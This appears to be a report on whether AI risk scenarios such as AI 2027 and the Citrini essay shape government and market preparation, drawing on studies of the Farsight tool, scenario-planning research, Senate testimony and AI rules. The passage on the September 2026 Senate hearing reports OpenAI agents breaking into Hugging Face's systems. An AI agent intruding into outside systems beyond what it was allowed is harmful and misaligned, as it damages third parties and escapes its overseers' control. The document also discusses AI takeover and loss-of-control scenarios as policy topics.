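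These are the study's clearest examples of a method producing something its user might otherwise have missed. But participants worked alone, and most had technical jobs. A personnel officer might have immediately thought of screening applicants, and the study didn't compare the tool with a group of people from different professions.

Users can still reject Farsight's suggestions. When it suggested that students who didn't use an AI maths tutor might feel left behind, some participants considered this an important harm, but others argued that an AI can't be responsible for harm to people who aren't using it. A group with that view would leave many bystanders out of its scenarios, however good the suggestions were. Some of the tool's ideas also seemed far-fetched, such as scammers using the maths tutor to explain fake investments.

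### Can a language model replace the missing member?

Farsight builds on AHA! (2023), an earlier framework that uses language models to generate stakeholders and short stories about how a classifier (a system that sorts things into categories) might affect them. According to Wang and colleagues, AHA!'s developers evaluated it by interviewing responsible AI researchers. Such interviews can show whether specialists find the suggestions useful, but not whether the people in the stories would recognise themselves.

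A language model's main advantage is that a group can ask it the same question many times for almost no money. Suppose it has a 1% chance of mentioning a particular danger each time. By the same formula as for a group of ten or twenty people, the chance that it mentions the danger at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the chance each time is only 0.01%, the chance over 100 attempts is about 1%. Repetition therefore helps with dangers that the model mentions occasionally, but hardly at all with those it almost never mentions. Unlike repeated attempts by the same model, a hundred people may each have a different chance of thinking of a given danger.

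Someone also has to read the long list and notice the unusual entries. If each of the 100 answers contains ten harms, the list has 1,000 entries, many of them repeats. A group that keeps only the most frequent entries will discard the unusual ones it was looking for. It would do better to merge the duplicates first and then read the rarest entries most carefully.

Wang and colleagues warn that language models may carry biases from their training data, and leave open whether such tools could make people focus on some harms and overlook others. Farsight's news panel has a similar limitation, because incident databases mostly miss harms that build up slowly. The study used PaLM 2, which is now several generations old. Newer models are far more capable and probably make fewer irrelevant suggestions, but their suggestions aren't necessarily more unusual. A ministry could test this by giving the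 same question to several models and several groups of people, then counting the distinct failure modes and affected populations each produced.

Some organisers may also ask a language model to answer as a nurse or a patient. This could be useful preparation, because the model was trained on far more accounts by nurses than any official has read, and its answers might include details such as tired staff no longer checking warnings. But they can't include what happened on a particular ward last night unless somebody wrote it down and gave the model the record. The answers also reflect the people whose experiences appear in the training data, who may not include patients who have little education or speak a minority language.

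Simulating several stakeholders and collecting their answers separately may be more useful than simulating a meeting, at least as a first step, because groups of AI agents did so badly in the hidden-profile experiments.

The fairest way to test a simulated stakeholder is to collect its answers before asking real stakeholders. A ministry could ask a model to answer as a night nurse and list ten dangers, then put the same question to ten night nurses who hadn't seen the model's list. Comparing the answers would show which dangers the simulation had missed. Any extra dangers on the model's list might be mistakes, or might be ones the nurses would recognise as soon as they read them.

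## Do scenarios change what governments and companies prepare for?

For a scenario to change a health ministry's plans, somebody there has to read it, take the danger more seriously as a result, and change a decision or a budget. Psychologists have tested whether stories change people's judgements. There is much less evidence that changed judgements lead to different policies.

### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

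Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, he reports that those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Carroll attributed this to availability, since people had just pictured the outcome.

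Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely if the outcome is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) described an invented disease to students. Students who imagined having a version with familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who only read about it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, imagining them made the disease seem less likely.

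If AI scenarios work like this, a group's makeup affects both which dangers it lists and how likely those dangers seem to readers. A night nurse can describe a tired colleague clicking past the software's warnings. Without her, the group might write only about "clinical risk", which gives an official nothing to picture. But a vivid account of an unlikely danger could also draw attention away from a dull and probable one.

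*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) reports field experiments with practising experts. After working through a scenario, experts tended to rate an investment more favourably if it would be useful in that future and less favourably if it wouldn't. Those who used several scenarios tended to prefer flexible options. A ministry that used several scenarios might likewise choose hospital software it could cancel after two years over a ten-year contract. However, the experts were judging investments in an exercise, while a ministry also has to find the money and persuade the people who prefer the longer contract.

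### Thin evidence of effects on policy

In the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), researchers at RAND and its European branch reviewed 52 pieces of research that evaluated scenarios or compared ways of using them. They found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits often claimed for scenarios.

Only one of the studies in the review measured whether organisations that use scenarios perform better. It covered two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, and found that scenario use was correlated with higher profits and returns on capital. According to the review, scenario users are most often large firms that plan more than ten years ahead. Such firms might do well for other reasons, or might take up scenario planning because they can afford it.

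Evidence on public policy was weaker still. A comparison of four exercises on global change suggested that people mostly used climate scenarios for further modelling, although they could also help to frame public debate. A review of foresight in general found that it had limited relevance to practical policy decisions. The clearest gains were in learning. At workshops in California, for example, a water agency's managers and stakeholders came to understand the challenges of climate change better and changed their views on how to respond.

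The European Environment Agency also describes how a scenario can fail after people have read it. Managers may reject a scenario if they have no workable way to meet the threat it describes. This could be a problem for stories of AI takeover, and a reason to publish a plan such as *AI 2040* alongside them. In government, it is often unclear who the client is because several departments share the problem. The people running a project may also disagree about what its scenarios mean. At the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research, an observer found three contradictory interpretations of the same scenario axes, and the project went ahead by publishing reports that treated the axes differently.

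The review is 17 years old and its researchers say they probably missed important work, so better evidence may now exist. It also covered planned exercises with an intended user. The best-known AI scenarios include stories that anyone can read online, whose effects are harder to trace.

### Who read *AI 2027*, and what followed?

US Vice President JD Vance is probably the most senior reader on record. In May 2025, he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Vance didn't name the paper or its author, but Douthat had just interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Mowshowitz quotes the exchange in *AI #117* and takes the paper to be *AI 2027*.

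Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. His answer follows the story's framing of a race between the two countries. Vance had at least considered a pause, though someone hoping the scenario would win support for one could call this a failure. Nobody recorded what he thought before reading the paper, so we can't tell whether it changed his view.

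Vance's other answers suggest that readers accept some of a scenario's warnings but not others. He worried about the collapse of cybersecurity and teenagers forming relationships with chatbots. He expected little mass unemployment, pointing out that there are more bank tellers now than when cash machines arrived. Job loss is a central harm in *AI 2027*, so either he wasn't persuaded on that point or he gave it less weight. A year later, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) quoted Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School as saying that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the workforce.

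Members of Congress also talked about loss of control in the months after *AI 2027* came out, but the subject wasn't new to them. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had warned a Senate subcommittee about it in July 2023. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from the 1999 Hollywood film *The Matrix* and called its "nightmare scenario" a wake-up call (US Congress, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that he was working on a bill to require advanced AI to be aligned with human values.

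The best-documented link between the scenario's writers and lawmakers came in 2026. AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* on 9 July and tentative proposals for US regulation on 5 August. On 30 September, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, asked a Senate subcommittee for much more transparency from AI companies and a shift of computing power away from automating AI research. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and gave 10% as an example of a lower share.

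The invitation shows that senators will listen to a scenario writer, but not that they invited him because of his scenario. Kokotajlo had also forecast AI progress for OpenAI and resigned partly over its conduct, which would interest senators anyway. And he argued mainly from a real event in July, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the break-in "loomed large" over the hearing, and that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why companies shouldn't have to pay for damage their systems cause.

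Semafor reports that after recent security incidents, Senator Bernie Sanders planned a briefing for both parties and a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. The audited scenarios contain little about AI breaking into outside organisations, so on this danger lawmakers seem to have responded more to real incidents than to the scenarios. The scenarios may still have helped by making loss of control more familiar before the incident, or by giving Kokotajlo remedies ready to present.

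### Takeover stories in policy debates

In the journal *AI and Ethics*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the stronger claim that stories of AI takeover and human extinction already influence policy and draw attention away from present harms. Their first example is a 2023 speech to the European Parliament in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the risk of extinction from AI from a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. They also cite SB 1047, a California bill that the center helped draft, which would have required safety testing and made companies liable for catastrophic harm.

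Von der Leyen's speech is good evidence of influence because its words can be traced to their source. But she was quoting a short statement signed by scientists, not a scenario, and a speech is not a plan. SB 1047 went further by setting out duties, but California's governor vetoed it. Another example seems mistaken. Bareis and colleagues name the investor Marc Andreessen among those whose ties to Vance helped bring extinction fears into US policymaking, but Andreessen is well known for dismissing those fears.

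The examples come from the paper's introduction. The paper mainly reviews 81 peer-reviewed articles on AI and existential risk to examine how plausible their futures are, and it does not study what governments did with them. The review found many bold claims with little support, and few articles that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. The *AI 2040* team admitted a similar weakness on politics. If officials rely on such work, they may learn more about what a hostile AI could do than about the institutions that would have to stop it.

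### The Citrini essay and the stock market

Citrini's essay about an economic crisis in 2028 seems to have had a much faster effect, though on investors rather than governments. It came out on Sunday 22 February 2026. The next day the Dow Jones index fell 1.7% and the S&P 500 fell 1.0%. Fortune reports that software stocks fell 3.82%, largely because of the fear the essay had caused.

Commentators disagreed about the cause:

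- TheStreet Pro called the essay the primary reason for the selling.
- CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) put tariffs first. On the Saturday, President Trump had raised a new tariff on imports from 10% to 15%.
- Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) linked a 13.1% fall in IBM's shares to new coding tools from Anthropic, and a 7.2% fall in American Express to the essay.
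- The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, said only that the essay "may have played a role". He compared it to the 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened some listeners who took it for news.

Both the tariff and the essay were public before the market opened on Monday, so the order of events doesn't settle the matter. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers, noted that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and even rose briefly before fears about AI took hold. This suggests that neither piece of weekend news was enough by itself, although the essay may have taken time to circulate among traders.

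The pattern of losses is more informative, because a tariff on imports doesn't obviously explain why software and payment companies did so much worse than the market. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that many companies named in the essay fell sharply, with the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each losing more than 9%.

Economists usually study such cases by estimating how far a share would have moved anyway:

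abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppose American Express normally moves 1.2% (an invented figure) for every 1% move in the S&P 500. On a day when the index fell 1.0%, the stock's expected return would be −1.2%. Its actual return was −7.2%, which leaves an abnormal return of −6.0%. That would show that something affected American Express more than the market, but not what it was. Citrini named companies that AI might harm, and those companies would also be likely to fall on news of better AI tools. A fairer test would compare them with equally exposed companies that the essay didn't name.

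The essay probably contributed to the fall, but nobody has shown by how much. Selling shares is also different from preparing for a crisis. Selling American Express shares protects an investor against a fall in their price, but it does nothing for an office worker who might lose a job. The US government's public response was dismissive. Deep News reports that Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called the essay "science fiction", though that doesn't rule out quieter planning.

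### Which harms do the rules name?

Another way to look for influence is to compare the scenarios with the harms that laws and company policies single out. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

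The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that companies signing its safety chapter must always assess. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability and lists others for further research. The table compares these documents with the audited parts of *AI 2027* and the UK scenarios.

| Harm | SB 53 | EU code's four risks | OpenAI's framework | Audited scenarios |
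|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Named | Named | Tracked | Central in both |
| AI escaping human control | Named | Named | Related abilities listed for research | Central in both |
| Large-scale manipulation | Not named | Named | Not tracked | Mentioned in both |
| AI speeding up its own development | Not named | Not named | Tracked | Drives the plot of *AI 2027* |
| Job loss and inequality | Not named | Not named | Not tracked | Central in both |
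| Concentrated power and wealth | Not named | Not named | Not tracked | Central in both |
| Discrimination | Not named | Not named | Not tracked | Absent from both |

The scenarios and the lists overlap most on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Job loss and concentrated power are central to both scenarios but missing from all three lists, so a harm doesn't get into the rules just because scenario writers stress it.

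The dates also suggest that *AI 2027* was not the source of the overlap. SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act, both from 2024, had already dealt with catastrophic misuse of AI, and OpenAI published the first version of its framework in 2023. Older scenarios could have influenced all of these, but so could laboratory tests, scientific papers or lobbying.

The scenarios and the rules may also have drawn on the same people. According to Bareis and colleagues, Bengio, who contributed to both *AI 2027* and the OECD paper, also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU code. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the advisory panel for its latest edition (Bengio, 2026) included nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. If one expert tells both a scenario team and a drafting committee to worry about loss of control, the danger will appear in both documents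 even if neither group reads the other's work. Better evidence of influence would be an unusual danger that first appeared in a scenario and that officials then cited when writing a rule.

The missing harms call for the same caution, because these documents concern the most powerful general-purpose models and other laws cover discrimination. The EU's AI Act, for instance, has separate requirements for AI used in hiring and lending. The code also directs companies to look for further risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But its first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in the main list of risks, and the final version doesn't. The drafters knew about this harm and chose to remove it, so inviting someone to point it out again would probably have made little difference.

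### Would other people ask for different remedies?

The rules above mostly place duties on the companies that develop AI, but members of the public seem to spread responsibility more widely. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, 40 people in the US read short scenarios about AI and the news, then named who should act and what they should do. Each person made 12 suggestions. After merging duplicates and removing ideas that policy couldn't carry out, the researchers had 228 pairs, covering 12 kinds of actor and 41 kinds of action.

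Another 86 people then rated how much they agreed with each suggestion and how high a priority it should have. The table shows how often the main actors appeared among all the suggestions and among the five highest-priority suggestions for each of ten harms.

| Who should act | Share of all suggestions | Share of top-priority suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 27% | 10% |
| Technology companies | 26% | 22% |
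| News publishers | 21% | 36% |
| Schools | 9% | 18% |

Participants suggested tasks for the government most often, but rated those tasks a high priority much less often. Schools were more prominent among the high-priority tasks than among the initial suggestions, because participants wanted them to teach pupils about AI's harms and how to judge what they read. Participants often suggested bans and strict limits on AI, but usually rated them near the bottom. An organiser who collected the public's ideas without asking anyone to rate them could easily conclude that people wanted bans.

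Some of the most popular ideas came from very few people. Only one suggestion was for technology companies to get users' consent before training personalisation systems on them, but it scored 6.24 out of 7 for agreement. Unions came up only in response to unemployment, where one proposal was for them to make employers follow fair practices when AI replaces staff. The researchers point out that current regulation seldom gives schools or unions a role. Kokotajlo's two requests to the Senate didn't give them one either, though he was addressing a different danger.

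That difference in subject is the main reason not to attribute the remedies to the participants' backgrounds. Anyone asked about misleading news is likely to think of publishers and schools, just as a question about runaway AI research is likely to bring computing power to mind. The study didn't ask a panel of experts the same questions, and its participants came from a recruitment website and didn't represent the US public. The researchers, not the participants, chose the harms, partly on one expert's view of which ones policy could address, and a language model wrote the scenarios.

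The researchers' filter also removed remedies that officials might not think of. Several people wanted families and friends to look after one another, for example by stepping in when someone becomes addicted to AI-generated content. The researchers turned some of these ideas into support for local communities and dropped the rest, because a government can't easily order this kind of care. A ministry planning for patients who depend on chatbots might still want to know that people would turn to their relatives first.

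Finally, the researchers used a language model to condense the ratings into one-page fact sheets for policymakers. In the process, they found that some popular ideas were impractical or risky, such as having governments punish people who share false information. The researchers call the sheets a proof of concept and say a real version would need a larger, representative sample. They didn't test whether reading one would lead an official to change a plan.
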